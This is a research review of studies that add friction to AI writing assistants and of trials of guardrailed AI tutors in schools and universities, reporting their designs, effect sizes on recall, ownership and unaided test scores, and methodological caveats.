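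| Restrict access to the answer | 15-second view | The user moves a slider to see the reply for 15 seconds, and can't copy it |
| Reshape the answer | One sentence | Each reply is a single sentence |
| Reshape the answer | Questions only | The chatbot (Elenchus) replies only with Socratic questions |

They rejected ideas that mainly made replies hard to read, such as shaking text and random capital letters. They also rejected long lockouts, which may suit an app that people want to use less but seemed excessive for a quick chatbot exchange.

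Each of the 24 participants wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power and genetically modified crops. They wrote one paragraph with each design, one with an ordinary chatbot and one alone, in an order that varied between participants. After each paragraph, they rated their workload and how strongly they felt the writing was their own.

Participants were then interviewed, after which they did 50 simple sums to clear their short-term memory. Next, they wrote down as much of each paragraph as they could remember, and two researchers scored each sentence as fully recalled, partly recalled or forgotten. Finally, participants tried to pick out one of their own sentences from four options that included a paraphrase of it.

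| | Workload above ordinary chatbot | Ownership (1 to 5) | Recall (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | – | 2.0 | 0.38 |
| Writing alone | +3.4 | 4.7 | 0.88 |
| Long prompt | +5.7 | 3.9 | 0.61 |
| Draft first | +2.1 | 3.0 | 0.45 |
| Hold keys | +4.6 | 3.0 | 0.61 |
| 15-second view | +5.7 | 3.2 | 0.67 |
| One sentence | +4.6 | 3.4 | 0.59 |
| Questions only | +5.6 | 4.3 | 0.78 |

Every design significantly increased workload and ownership compared with the ordinary chatbot. All except "draft first" also significantly improved recall. The questions-only design had the largest gain, from 0.38 to 0.78.

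People took about 3.2 minutes per paragraph with the ordinary chatbot and 4.5 minutes alone. With the six designs, they averaged 5.2 to 6.6 minutes, and the long prompt was the slowest. On average, people finished sooner, felt more ownership and remembered more when they wrote alone than when they used any of the six designs.

Chen and Gero did not score the quality of the paragraphs, so the experiment can't show whether the chatbots helped people write better ones. But if a designer only wants people to remember a short text and feel responsible for it, the simplest option may be to have them write it themselves.

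### Why people remembered more

The ordinary chatbot let people paste its reply into their paragraph, and people may remember little of text they didn't write. The 15-second view blocked copying, and holding four keys occupied both hands, so these designs may have improved recall simply because people had to write the words themselves. Researchers could test this by adding an ordinary chatbot with copying switched off. With friction, people also spent longer on each paragraph, which could have helped them remember it.

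The "draft first" design raised recall by only 0.07. Chen and Gero suggest that people contributed an idea, then adopted the chatbot's finished prose without reworking it. Some employees in the study by Ashktorab's team similarly wrote their own reply first and then added the AI's text to it. The long-prompt design limited the chatbot to about half as many words as the user had written, so the user contributed more throughout.

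That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The published results compare each design only with the ordinary chatbot. The confidence interval for the gain in recall runs from −0.07 to 0.24 for "draft first" and from 0.09 to 0.41 for the long prompt. These intervals overlap so much that the two designs may have similar effects.

Only the two designs that changed the form of the chatbot's answer, one-sentence replies and questions only, significantly improved participants' ability to recognise their own sentence. Judging from the averages, 15 of the 24 participants recognised it after using the ordinary chatbot, compared with all 24 after one-sentence replies and 23 after questions only. Neither of the two designs gave people a finished paragraph to adopt, so they had to choose more of the wording themselves.

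Participants took the memory tests in the same session as the writing, which lasted about an hour. The tests measured how well people remembered their own paragraphs, not whether they understood the subject better or could write a better paragraph the following week.

### Effort on the task and effort on the interface

Chen and Gero argue that friction is productive when it makes a person spend effort on the task, by forming an argument, interpreting a reply or putting an answer together. They distinguish this from effort spent on the interface, which goes into meeting a rule or getting the text back on the screen.

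One participant found the questions-only chatbot useful because it suggested directions to think in. When using the two designs that restricted access, the same person was preoccupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info". Another participant couldn't scroll properly while holding down the keys.

The same design can cause either kind of effort. One participant said writing a long prompt made them think and produced better answers, most of which came from their own ideas. Another felt they were writing just to fill space, and some people padded their prompts to reach the minimum length.

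When the chatbot replied in one sentence at a time, people sent an average of 6.0 messages per paragraph, compared with 2.1 to the ordinary chatbot. One participant asked in turn for a thesis, a claim, an explanation, evidence and examples. They were planning an argument, but someone could also send many messages just to collect the chatbot's usual answer sentence by sentence.

The user's stage of work matters too. One participant who had already decided what to argue wanted supporting facts and was frustrated to get more questions. Others wanted to write alone and use AI only for editing. In interviews, many participants said they would like a chatbot that switches between questions and direct help.

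In *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers who received deliberately unfinished AI output, some found the friction "liberating" while others experienced it only as a hindrance. The study suggests that one reason may be that people differ in their general disposition towards friction.

Workload ratings can't separate effort on the task from effort on the interface. The questions-only design and the 15-second view added almost the same workload, 5.6 and 5.7 points, though participants described the effort very differently. A product team could instead log the time people spend writing and revising separately from the time they spend operating the controls.

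Chen and Gero's experiment can't show which design best reduces overreliance, because participants gave opinions on open questions and the researchers did not plant errors or record whether people accepted wrong answers. Some of the designs could even make errors harder to catch. Someone who loses sight of a reply every 15 seconds will find it harder to compare the reply with a source, and a one-sentence reply may leave out the reasoning that would have exposed a mistake.

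The study had only 24 participants, who each used every design for a few minutes, so it is better for generating ideas than for ranking the designs. Other experiments cover single steps in more detail.

### Asking for longer prompts

Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, asked 31 people to produce short stories of 150 to 200 words. On a seven-point scale, people's average sense of ownership was 1.8 when they gave the AI a three-word prompt, 3.9 with a prompt of 50 to 100 words, 4.6 with one of 150 to 200 words, and 6.3 when they wrote the story themselves. In a second experiment, prompts of 200 to 250 words did not increase ownership further, so people who typed more words than the finished story contained still felt less ownership than people who wrote it alone.

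A strict minimum prompt length would annoy people with a simple request, so Joshi and Vogel also tried letting users send a short prompt if they held down the submit button. The required time fell as the prompt grew and reached zero at 150 words. In an experiment with 156 people, prompts averaged 35 words with an ordinary button, 77 words when the longest hold was 20 seconds, and 75 words when it was 60 seconds.

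Those averages combine two groups, because people mostly wrote either 50 words or fewer, or 150 or more. On their first story, about half of those who faced the delay lengthened their prompt after first trying to send it, while 46% left the length unchanged. Some had already written a long prompt, and others preferred to hold the button. Tripling the maximum delay made no significant difference, so a designer who tries this should start with the shorter delay.

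In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, Joshi and Vogel (2025) tested whether this kind of friction increases psychological ownership as well as prompt length. They compared the held button with a slider that people had to move up and down as many as 225 times to send a very short prompt. Among 29 participants, median ownership on a 100-point scale was 28 with an ordinary button, 41 with the held button and 48 with the slider. Everyone used the ordinary button first, so practice or growing interest in the task may explain some of the increase.

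In a follow-up with 30 other people, the system also suggested details to add whenever the user stopped typing. The median prompt grew to about 150 words with both kinds of friction, but people did not feel significantly more ownership than those in the first experiment. In that first experiment, ownership correlated more strongly with mental demand (0.50) than with prompt length (0.28). Word count is therefore a poor measure of how much someone has contributed.

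Higher ownership ratings also don't prove that people thought harder about a text, because physical effort alone might make it feel like theirs. One participant said that moving the slider created a slightly deeper connection to the story because it felt like work. The same caution applies to Chen and Gero's results, where ownership rose with all six designs.

### Unlocking the AI's writing after the user contributes

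A designer can also check what users have written instead of counting words. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) asked people to write at least 200 words on the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. One group had a chatbot that began as a tutor and would write text for them only after their essay contained a position and at least one argument for it. A second group had an ordinary chatbot from the start, and a third wrote without AI.

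A fourth group also began with the tutor, but the chatbot unlocked on a timer, regardless of what they wrote. Each person's timer was set to the time someone in the first group had taken to unlock the chatbot. This comparison helps separate the effect of contributing from the effect of waiting.

After writing, all participants judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources, without AI help. Four were sound, and four misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support. This task comes closer to testing overreliance than Chen and Gero's memory tests do, because participants had to find errors in AI text.

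The final analysis included 398 people. Those who had to contribute before unlocking the chatbot spent longer writing than people with the ordinary chatbot, but finished judging the passages faster. Total time did not differ significantly between the groups. The people who had to contribute first also sent more prompts than either of the other groups with AI, so the friction did not discourage them from using it.

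They were again faster than the timer group at judging the passages, about as accurate at spotting errors, and better at identifying the type of error. Su and colleagues take this as evidence that contributing has a benefit beyond that of waiting. People who had worked out an argument may have known the sources better.

But the researchers recruited the timer group later instead of assigning people to it at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. People who had put more effort into the essay might also have rushed the second task because they were tired, though their accuracy was not obviously worse. A faster check that catches about as many errors is a modest gain for a designer who mainly wants to reduce missed errors.

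This approach also needs software that can recognise a writer's contribution. Su and colleagues tested theirs on 30 essays whose parts researchers had already labelled. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed and false detections, was 91.5%. Even with a score this high, such software will sometimes block a writer who has done the thinking or let through one who hasn't. A button for reporting mistakes would help writers who are wrongly blocked.

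### Adding a step before the answer opens

Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested adding a second button in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*. A short quiz first estimated how good each of their 100 participants was at US foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology. Participants then answered multiple-choice questions on these topics and could click to see an AI's answer.

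In the friction group, people who had scored higher than the AI on a topic saw a message when they clicked for its answer. The message showed the AI's accuracy and their own, and they had to click again to confirm that they wanted the answer. Of the 53 people in the friction group, 49 got this extra step in mathematics, 42 in foreign policy, 12 in computer science and none in biology.

The friction group opened significantly fewer AI answers, and the group's accuracy did not change significantly on any topic. Collins and colleagues interpret this as reduced overreliance, but participants could open an answer without accepting it. Several participants said they clicked out of curiosity or to check an answer they had already chosen. The researchers did not report how often people followed the AI when it was wrong.

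The group also opened fewer answers in biology, where nobody had encountered the second button. The AI was right on about 90% of the biology questions and only 30% of those in mathematics, so people who avoided it in biology were giving up its best help. This did not lower the group's average score in biology, where both groups got about 67% of the questions right.

Collins and colleagues suggest that people told of the AI's weakness in one topic assumed it was weak in others, or that the message made them more confident in themselves. If so, the message may have mattered more than the extra click. Some participants gave the accuracy figures as their reason for not clicking. Researchers could separate the two effects by testing the message and the second button each on its own.

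A designer could also try to limit the spillover by naming the topics where the AI does well, which this experiment did not do. Estimating the user's ability also needs care, because the quiz had only five questions per topic. Someone who gets 30% of mathematics questions right, the same as the AI, has a 47% chance of getting at least two of five right by luck. The system would then tell them they were better than the AI.

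Simply delaying the answer carries a different risk, which is that users may think more highly of it. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) made 240 people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each reply while they did writing or advice tasks. The length of the wait did not change how people used the chatbot, but those who waited 2 seconds rated its replies as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer did.

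Many participants assumed that the AI was thinking during the wait. A pause meant to make people more careful could therefore make a wrong answer seem better considered. Tan and colleagues did not test whether people accepted more errors after a longer wait. Until someone does, it would be sensible to tell users that the pause is for them to think, and to avoid messages such as "Analysing your request".

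### Making learners work with generated code

Friction can also come between receiving an answer and using it. Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, tested seven ways to make programming students engage with code before they could use it. Some students had to type over the code, put scrambled lines in order, write code from an outline, or find errors that the AI had inserted on purpose. Others had to explain parts of the code or do one of two further exercises:

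- **Lead and reveal.** The AI asks what the program should do next, and shows each line of code after the student has answered.
- **Trace and predict.** The student runs the code step by step and predicts the values it will produce.

In the first study, 82 students practised with one of the seven techniques or with ordinary AI code and an explanation, then wrote programs without AI. The lead-and-reveal group had the highest average score, but no technique was significantly better than ordinary AI code. Each group had only 10 or 11 students, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

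The researchers revised the two techniques above and tested them on 42 other students, each of whom used both techniques and ordinary AI code.

| | Ordinary AI code | Lead and reveal | Trace and predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided score, first study | 31.5 | 58.3 | 54.1 |
| Unaided score, second study | 57.6 | 55.0 | 64.3 |
| Practice time, second study | 7.8 minutes | 14.3 minutes | 20.9 minutes |

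The differences in unaided scores were again not significant, and lead and reveal went from the highest average to the lowest. Students practised for nearly twice as long with lead and reveal as with ordinary AI code, and nearly three times as long with trace and predict, but neither technique clearly improved what they could do alone.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues still favour lead and reveal because students' confidence matched their later scores better. The correlation was 0.26 with lead and reveal, 0.16 with ordinary code and 0.15 with trace and predict. Only the first was statistically significant, but that doesn't show it was significantly higher than the others. The reported p-values also fit a calculation that treats 84 results as independent, although they came from 42 students with two results each. With a sample of 42, a correlation of 0.26 would not be significant.

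The students' comments support the distinction between effort on the task and effort on the interface. Some found typing over finished code tedious and repetitive, while many said lead and reveal guided them through solving the problem. Lead and reveal did not significantly increase their workload, even though its questions were harder than those in trace and predict. But students can find an exercise more meaningful without learning more from it, and neither study had a group that practised without AI.

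## Withholding answers from students

The lead-and-reveal exercise slowed programming students down but still gave them the finished code. A guardrailed tutor is designed never to give the solution. Evaluations of such a tutor should measure how students do on an unaided test, not the work they do with its help.

### How a guardrailed tutor works

Suppose a student has to work out how many ways five books can stand on a shelf if two of them must be side by side. An ordinary chatbot gives the answer, 48. A guardrailed tutor might suggest treating the two books as one and ask how many objects are left to arrange. The student counts four, which can stand in 24 orders. If the student stops there, the tutor asks whether the two paired books can swap places. They can, which doubles the total to 48.

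A student who copied the answer, 48, would get the same homework mark as one who worked it out. The difference would show in an exam that asked how many ways six people can queue if two of them must stand together.

Like most Socratic assistants, such a tutor can be an ordinary language model with a system instruction. The instruction should include the right answer, or the hints may mislead students. It also helps to list common mistakes. If the instruction lists the forgotten second order, the tutor can identify the mistake when a student answers 24.

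### The trial in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025) is the best-known test of this idea. Nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, covering about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, and students practised, then sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

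The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only textbooks and notes, a second also had an ordinary GPT-4 chat window, and a third had GPT-4 set up as a tutor with guardrails. For each problem, the tutor's instructions contained a correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes. Staff made sure nobody opened other websites.

| Score out of 100 | Books and notes | Ordinary chatbot | Guardrailed tutor |
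|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without help | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. On the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI, while the tutor group did about as well as those students. The margin of error for the tutor group's difference runs from about three points worse to two points better, so the trial is evidence against both a large gain and a large loss.

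Most education trials report results in standard deviations, which measure how widely students' scores are spread. The chatbot group's loss of 5.4 points is about 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a typical class to about the 42nd percentile.

Students misjudged both tools. Those who used the chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those who used the tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. A school that relied on a student survey would have wrongly concluded that the chatbot did no harm and that the tutor helped.

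### Copied answers or wrong answers?

Bastani and colleagues considered two explanations for the harm. The chatbot might have taught students its own mistakes, or students might have relied on it too heavily and missed out on the practice. When the researchers sent the chatbot the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time.

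The chatbot's errors in reasoning sharply lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems, which suggests that they did not cause the harm. If they had, students should have lost most on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot often got wrong. The chat logs also support the crutch explanation. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the vast majority of chatbot users simply asked for the answer, while tutor users attempted the problems and asked for help.

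The same analysis doesn't entirely rule out the chatbot's mistakes as a cause. It implies that an error-free chatbot would have lowered exam scores by about 3.5 points instead of 5.4, and the margin of error for that estimate includes zero.

Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which removes one possible source of harm but makes copying their answers more rewarding. The analysis suggests that an error-free chatbot would have raised practice scores by about 36 points, as much as the guardrailed tutor did, and teachers would have had even less sign that anything was wrong.

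The trial also can't separate the effect of withholding answers from the effect of the tutor having the correct solutions. The tutor had them but didn't reveal them, while the chatbot had to work out its own answers, which it gave to students. To isolate the effect of withholding, researchers would need a third version that has the correct solutions and reveals them on request.

It is also unclear why students learned no more from the tutor than from their textbooks. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues suggest in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) that students may have lost interest once they realised the tutor wouldn't give them answers. But their practice scores more than doubled, so the tutor was evidently helping them a lot. Its hints may have helped them through problems they still couldn't start alone.

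### Holding the tutor back for ten minutes

Another way to discourage copying is to leave the AI unrestricted but make students work alone first. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, predicted this would help but found the opposite.

In one experiment, 334 university students in Berlin had 25 minutes to study a seven-page excerpt from an economics textbook. One group had only the text. A second could also question an AI tutor throughout, and a third got the tutor after ten minutes of reading. The tutor answered questions using the course material. Everyone then took a 25-question multiple-choice test without the text or the tutor, and earned 25 cents for each right answer.

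Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who had only the text. Students who had to read first scored 0.13 higher than the text-only group, which was not a significant difference. The gap of 0.21 between the two groups with AI narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.066), so the trial is stronger evidence that making students wait didn't help than that it did harm.

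Students with open access still read for an average of 5.7 minutes before asking anything, and asked more questions as they went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor became available, then asked fewer and fewer. Fischer and colleagues think that open access let students clear up confusion as it arose, while the delay made them store up questions.

The students who waited also had ten fewer minutes with the tutor, and the trial can't separate the effect of less time from that of a later start. However, they sent slightly more questions (7.0 on average, compared with 6.1), so they did not simply get less help.

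As in Turkey, students' opinions were unreliable. They thought it best to read for 15 to 17 minutes before using the tutor, longer than the delay the researchers imposed. Only the group that had to wait enjoyed studying significantly more than students who had just the text. The two groups with AI were about equally confident in their results.

The tutor seemed to help most when students started with little knowledge of the subject, and when they were less prone to procrastination or distraction. Fischer and colleagues call these patterns only suggestive because the groups were small.

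### Three right answers in a row

Oreopoulos and colleagues tried to give students a reason to learn from hints rather than hurry past them. More than 6,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8 around Chattanooga, Tennessee, used a mathematics practice program called NUMI for one lesson in March 2026 and took a short test about a week later. Half, chosen at random, had an AI tutor with guardrails. Separately, half had to get three questions right in a row before they could move on. Getting the tutor to solve one question then helps little, because the pupil still has to solve the next.

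NUMI's tutor did not rely on pupils to start a conversation:

- **Before an attempt**, pupils could press a button for help with the first step. The tutor offered two possible steps, one correct and one based on a common misconception, and explained which was right after the pupil had chosen. The button then disappeared until the pupil had attempted two more questions.
- **After a first mistake**, the tutor took the pupil through the solution step by step. After later mistakes, it alternated between showing the solution and giving another walkthrough.

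Pupils without the tutor tried each question first and saw a full worked solution if they got it wrong. This was a tougher comparison for the tutor's guided help than a textbook would have been.

The three-in-a-row rule made pupils without the AI tutor attempt 4.6 more questions in the first exercise and spend 6.7 more minutes on it. It raised the share who reached three in a row by 28.7 percentage points, but had no detectable effect on what pupils could do a week later.

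One reason may be that three right answers in a row are weak evidence of understanding. The 4.6 extra questions led to only 1.2 more right answers. A pupil who learns nothing and has a 50% chance of getting each question right has a 51% chance of three in a row within ten questions. Oreopoulos and colleagues add that some pupils may have understood the material during the lesson and then forgotten it.

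Among pupils who had to follow the rule, those with the tutor got their next answer after a mistake right 8.5 percentage points more often than those without it. They needed about one fewer attempt to get back to a right answer, though it took them 2.9 minutes longer. A week later, 40.2% of them correctly answered the question matching the first exercise, compared with 37.0% of those without the tutor. The two groups did equally well on a matching question from a topic they hadn't practised, which suggests that any gain came from the practice.

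That gain of about three percentage points is small and uncertain (p = 0.065), and it was measured with one test question per pupil. But practising the exercise without the tutor or the rule added only about 4.3 points, so an extra three from a single lesson would be worth having.

The guardrailed tutor showed no clear benefit for pupils who could move on freely, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that its effect was different for pupils who had to keep going. The tutor also took up lesson time, so pupils who had it completed fewer questions. A teacher with many topics to review might reasonably prefer the worked solutions.

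### A university assistant that mostly gave answers

The largest reported harm comes from a trial at the University of Maryland, described by Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*. In autumn 2025, they randomly chose half of 30 instructors to add an AI study assistant to their courses, which together had 2,379 students. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had access to the assistant, and recorded participation in online course activities was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all courses, including those without a comparison section of the same course, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

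The assistant could withhold answers but rarely did. Instructors could choose between a mode that answered directly and a tutor mode that guided students towards the answer. According to a passage that Bartanen (2026) quotes in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement*, direct answers were the default, and only two instructors had the tutor mode switched on at the end of term. In the same passage, the Maryland researchers say that their findings do not establish the effects of an assistant that gives more guidance. Liu, Sweet and colleagues report that students asked for information, explanations or solutions in about 74% of requests, and for feedback on their own work in only 0.7%.

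The trial is therefore not evidence against guardrailed tutors. It is also weak evidence that giving answers harms learning, because only about 15% of students with access used the assistant, and around 40% of those used it in just one session. For that 15% to account for the whole loss, their grades would have had to drop by about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 ÷ 0.15), enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%, which one or two chats could hardly cause.

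The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* page reports that the results held even for students who had access to the assistant but never used it. If the effect is real, something other than using the assistant must have caused it in those students. For example, instructors might have taught differently once they had an assistant in the course, or students might have felt freer to use ChatGPT. The loss could also reflect differences between instructors, since there were only 15 in each group and course grades depend partly on who marks the work. An unaided test, set and marked in the same way for everyone, would have removed the differences in marking.

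Bartanen, a professor of education, argues that the trial's most important finding is how few students used the tool. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the university's provost told Inside Higher Ed the study had no clear findings, and that the university has held off on a wider launch. Low use is a common problem with optional tutors, including Khan Academy's Khanmigo, and it can leave a trial with little evidence about the tutor itself.

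### Giving students a limited number of hints

Designers can also limit how much help an AI gives. In *AI Literacy Over Tool Design*, Azimi (2026) randomly assigned 33 master's students at Delft University of Technology to use either an AI coach or any AI tools they liked during seven weeks of programming labs. The coach gave increasingly specific hints but never wrote code. Students could ask it for at most 25 hints and use it for at most 15 minutes per session, and they had to write a short reflection at the end.

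The two groups got equivalent marks on their assignments and improved by similar amounts on a test of concepts. Students with the coach became more confident, but many managed their limited hints badly. Some used most of their hints on the first problems and had few left for the harder ones at the end, while others saved their hints and finished with most of them unused. A few looked at the screens of classmates who had unrestricted AI.

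The study had groups of only 16 and 17 students, so it had a good chance of detecting only differences of about one standard deviation or more, several times the effects in the larger trials. The assignments also didn't test what students could do without AI, since the marking scheme included responsible use of AI and students with the coach could use ordinary AI tools at home.

Azimi concludes that students' ability to control their own use of AI matters more than the design of the tool. Students who had made rules for themselves, such as writing a solution first and using AI only to check it, got better marks in both groups. But students chose whether to make rules, and well-organised students might both make rules and get good marks anyway. The finding is a reason to test whether teaching such rules helps, which would be cheaper than building a coach.

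One of the coach's effects lasted beyond the lab. Students said that even at home, where nothing limited their use of AI, they would stop to consider whether a question was worth a hint. If that habit persisted, a hint limit could be useful even without affecting marks during the course.

### Why the results differ

Three of these trials included a group that practised without AI and then took a test without it, so their results are the easiest to compare.

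| Trial and type of help | When students could see a full answer | What students were working for | Unaided test, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, chatbot | Any time, though often wrong | Marks for practice and exam | 0.19 standard deviations lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, guardrailed tutor | Never, by design | Marks for practice and exam | No clear difference |
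| Fischer and colleagues, open access | Any time | Money for the test | 0.34 standard deviations higher |
| Fischer and colleagues, delayed access | After 10 minutes | Money for the test | 0.13 higher, not significant |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues, tutor with rule | After a mistake | Three right answers in a row | 3.1 percentage points higher, p = 0.065 |

Open access to AI harmed students in Turkey and helped students in Berlin, most likely because their tasks differed. The Turkish students were learning to solve problems, and finished solutions replaced the practice they needed. In Berlin, students were learning what a text said, so explanations of difficult paragraphs gave them more to learn from. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it, some with ordinary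 AI tools. Those who had used AI did better on later tests taken without it, which fits this pattern.

A tutor could therefore withhold solutions to exercises but explain concepts freely. In the book problem, it would explain what a permutation is to anyone who asked, but not reveal that the answer is 48. None of these trials compared that policy with withholding everything.

Incentives may also explain part of the difference. In Turkey, practice counted towards students' grades, so copying an answer could earn marks immediately. In Berlin, students earned money only from the tests and their estimates of their scores, and they couldn't leave early, so they gained nothing by using the tutor to avoid work. Ordinary homework is more like the Turkish trial, because students get credit for handing it in and can stop when it's finished. A school could change these incentives by giving no marks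 for practice done with AI, or by marking it only for effort.

The trials also differed in when students got help. In Berlin, students got access to the tutor after ten minutes, whether or not they were stuck. In Tennessee, most of the help came after a mistake, when the pupil had a specific error to understand. This suggests that designers should offer help after an attempt rather than after a set time, although neither trial compared the two.

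The trials can't show what difference age made, because the school pupils in Turkey and Tennessee had different tasks and incentives from the university students in Berlin. Prior knowledge may matter more, since a hint helps only students who can act on it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which beginners who got only prompts to reflect often failed to act on them.

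Hints also seem to work better when they are adapted to the student. In a trial in UK classrooms, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), students who got only a pre-written hint solved 56.2% of later problems. Students who had a conversation with a human tutor or a human-supervised AI tutor did better. It is less clear what a guardrailed tutor should do when a student stays stuck. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) found no earlier study of whether such tutors adapt their help as a student stays stuck for longer.

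The trials with unaided tests were also short. The Turkish students had four sessions, with an exam at the end of each, and the Tennessee pupils had one lesson and a test a week later. A small effect from a single lesson could grow over a year of practice, or disappear as students get bored or learn to get answers out of the AI.

One longer trial suggests that the choice of exercises can matter even when every student's tutor withholds answers. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026) describes a five-month Python course in which nearly 800 Taiwanese high-school students used such a tutor. Half worked through the problems in a fixed order, while software adjusted the difficulty for the others. Those with adjusted problems practised for about twice as long and did better on the final exam. The researchers put the gain at six to nine months of schooling, though the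 tutor's inventor called the conversion "not a perfect estimate". Since every student's tutor withheld answers, the trial can't show whether withholding them helped.

A designer building on these results could have the tutor ask for an attempt, respond to a mistake with a hint, and show a worked solution if a second hint fails. The student would then have to solve a new problem of the same kind with the tutor switched off. This last step gives students a reason to study the solution and gives the teacher a small unaided test after every exercise. It also makes hiding the answer less important, which is useful when students can switch off the guardrails or open another chatbot. Nobody has tested this exact sequence, and a trial should include a group that gets the same problems and worked solutions without AI.

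## Checking whether people use the slower tool

A guardrailed tutor can help only the students who use it, and in most experiments researchers make sure that people do. They pay participants to finish, and in the Turkish trial staff kept students off other websites. Oreopoulos and Low point out in *One Click Away* (2026) that several trials of AI tutors also started the conversation for the student. In an ordinary classroom or office, people can leave the tool closed.

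Low use can make a real benefit hard to detect. Suppose a tutor raises test scores by 0.30 standard deviations in a laboratory, where students use it after every mistake. If the benefit is proportional to use, students who use it after one mistake in six gain only 0.05. A trial would need about 36 times as many students to detect the smaller effect, so a team that planned its trial around the laboratory result would probably conclude that the tutor doesn't work.

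### Two years of Khanmigo in Tennessee

Khan Academy is a non-profit whose website offers exercises and videos. In 2023 it launched Khanmigo, a chatbot that coaches students with hints and questions without giving them answers. Oreopoulos and Low tested the website and the chatbot together from 2024 to 2026 in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, the same district where Oreopoulos and colleagues tried the three-in-a-row rule.

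Pupils who were behind in mathematics already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight with a teacher or specialist. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy. Pupils in those grades could open Khanmigo from the exercise page by clicking an icon or a suggested request. The other grades continued their usual sessions, which included other practice software in 14 of the 18 schools.

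Pupils in the chosen grades practised on Khan Academy for an average of about 30 minutes a week. Each term, they gained 1.3 more national percentile ranks than pupils in the other grades (p = 0.04). This extra gain was about 0.06 standard deviations per school year across both years, and 0.08 in the second year alone. The first year showed no clear effect, but the difference between the two years could easily be due to chance.

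### What pupils did with the tutor

In the second year's data, Oreopoulos and Low matched 563 pupils' messages to their exercise records. Of these pupils, 96% messaged Khanmigo at least once. But the median pupil messaged it on a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The most active tenth of pupils messaged it in at least half of those sessions.

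The researchers also sorted the messages by type. The examples below are lightly paraphrased.

| Type of message | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to Khanmigo's question, with little or no explanation | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| Click on a suggested request | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer" |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Minimal reply or request for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
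| Off-task | 9.3% | "say a joke" |

The 14.5% figure doesn't measure how many messages took thought. Khanmigo works by asking questions, so a pupil who types a number may be answering one of them. A pupil could also work hard on a problem and send only short answers.

Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reports that many pupils tried to get the answer out of Khanmigo and largely stopped using it when it refused. The trial doesn't show that pupils stopped because of refusals. Requests for the answer belonged to a category that made up 12.6% of messages and included other kinds of message too. Pupils still in the remedial sessions started about 2.6 chats a week in both autumn 2025 and spring 2026, so their average use did not fall sharply during the year. Some pupils may still have given up after a refusal while others used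 it more.

On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy changed the exercise page so that the chat opened by itself shortly after the page loaded. Pupils no longer had to click to open it, but they still had to decide to ask for help. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils sent messages, including after mistakes. Their before-and-after comparison could have missed a small effect, but it suggests that the extra click was not the main obstacle.

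### Did the tutor add anything?

The trial can't separate the effect of Khanmigo from that of the rest of the programme, because the chosen grades got the exercises and the chatbot together. Separating them would have required a third group with Khan Academy but no Khanmigo.

Oreopoulos and Low instead compare the gain with Khan Academy's results without AI. They estimate that each hour of practice raised scores by 0.0072 standard deviations. An earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo found an average gain of 0.0047 per hour, and 0.0086 in classrooms where pupils mastered skills most efficiently. Practice alone could therefore account for the whole gain. But the margin of error in the Tennessee estimate runs from about zero to 0.015, so the tutor may also have helped.

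Among the pupils who had Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills each week improved more. Chatting more was not linked to greater improvement once the analysis allowed for the number of skills mastered. This is weak evidence against the tutor. If Khanmigo helps pupils by getting them to master more skills, an analysis that holds mastery constant will hide that benefit. Pupils who ask for more help may also be struggling most.

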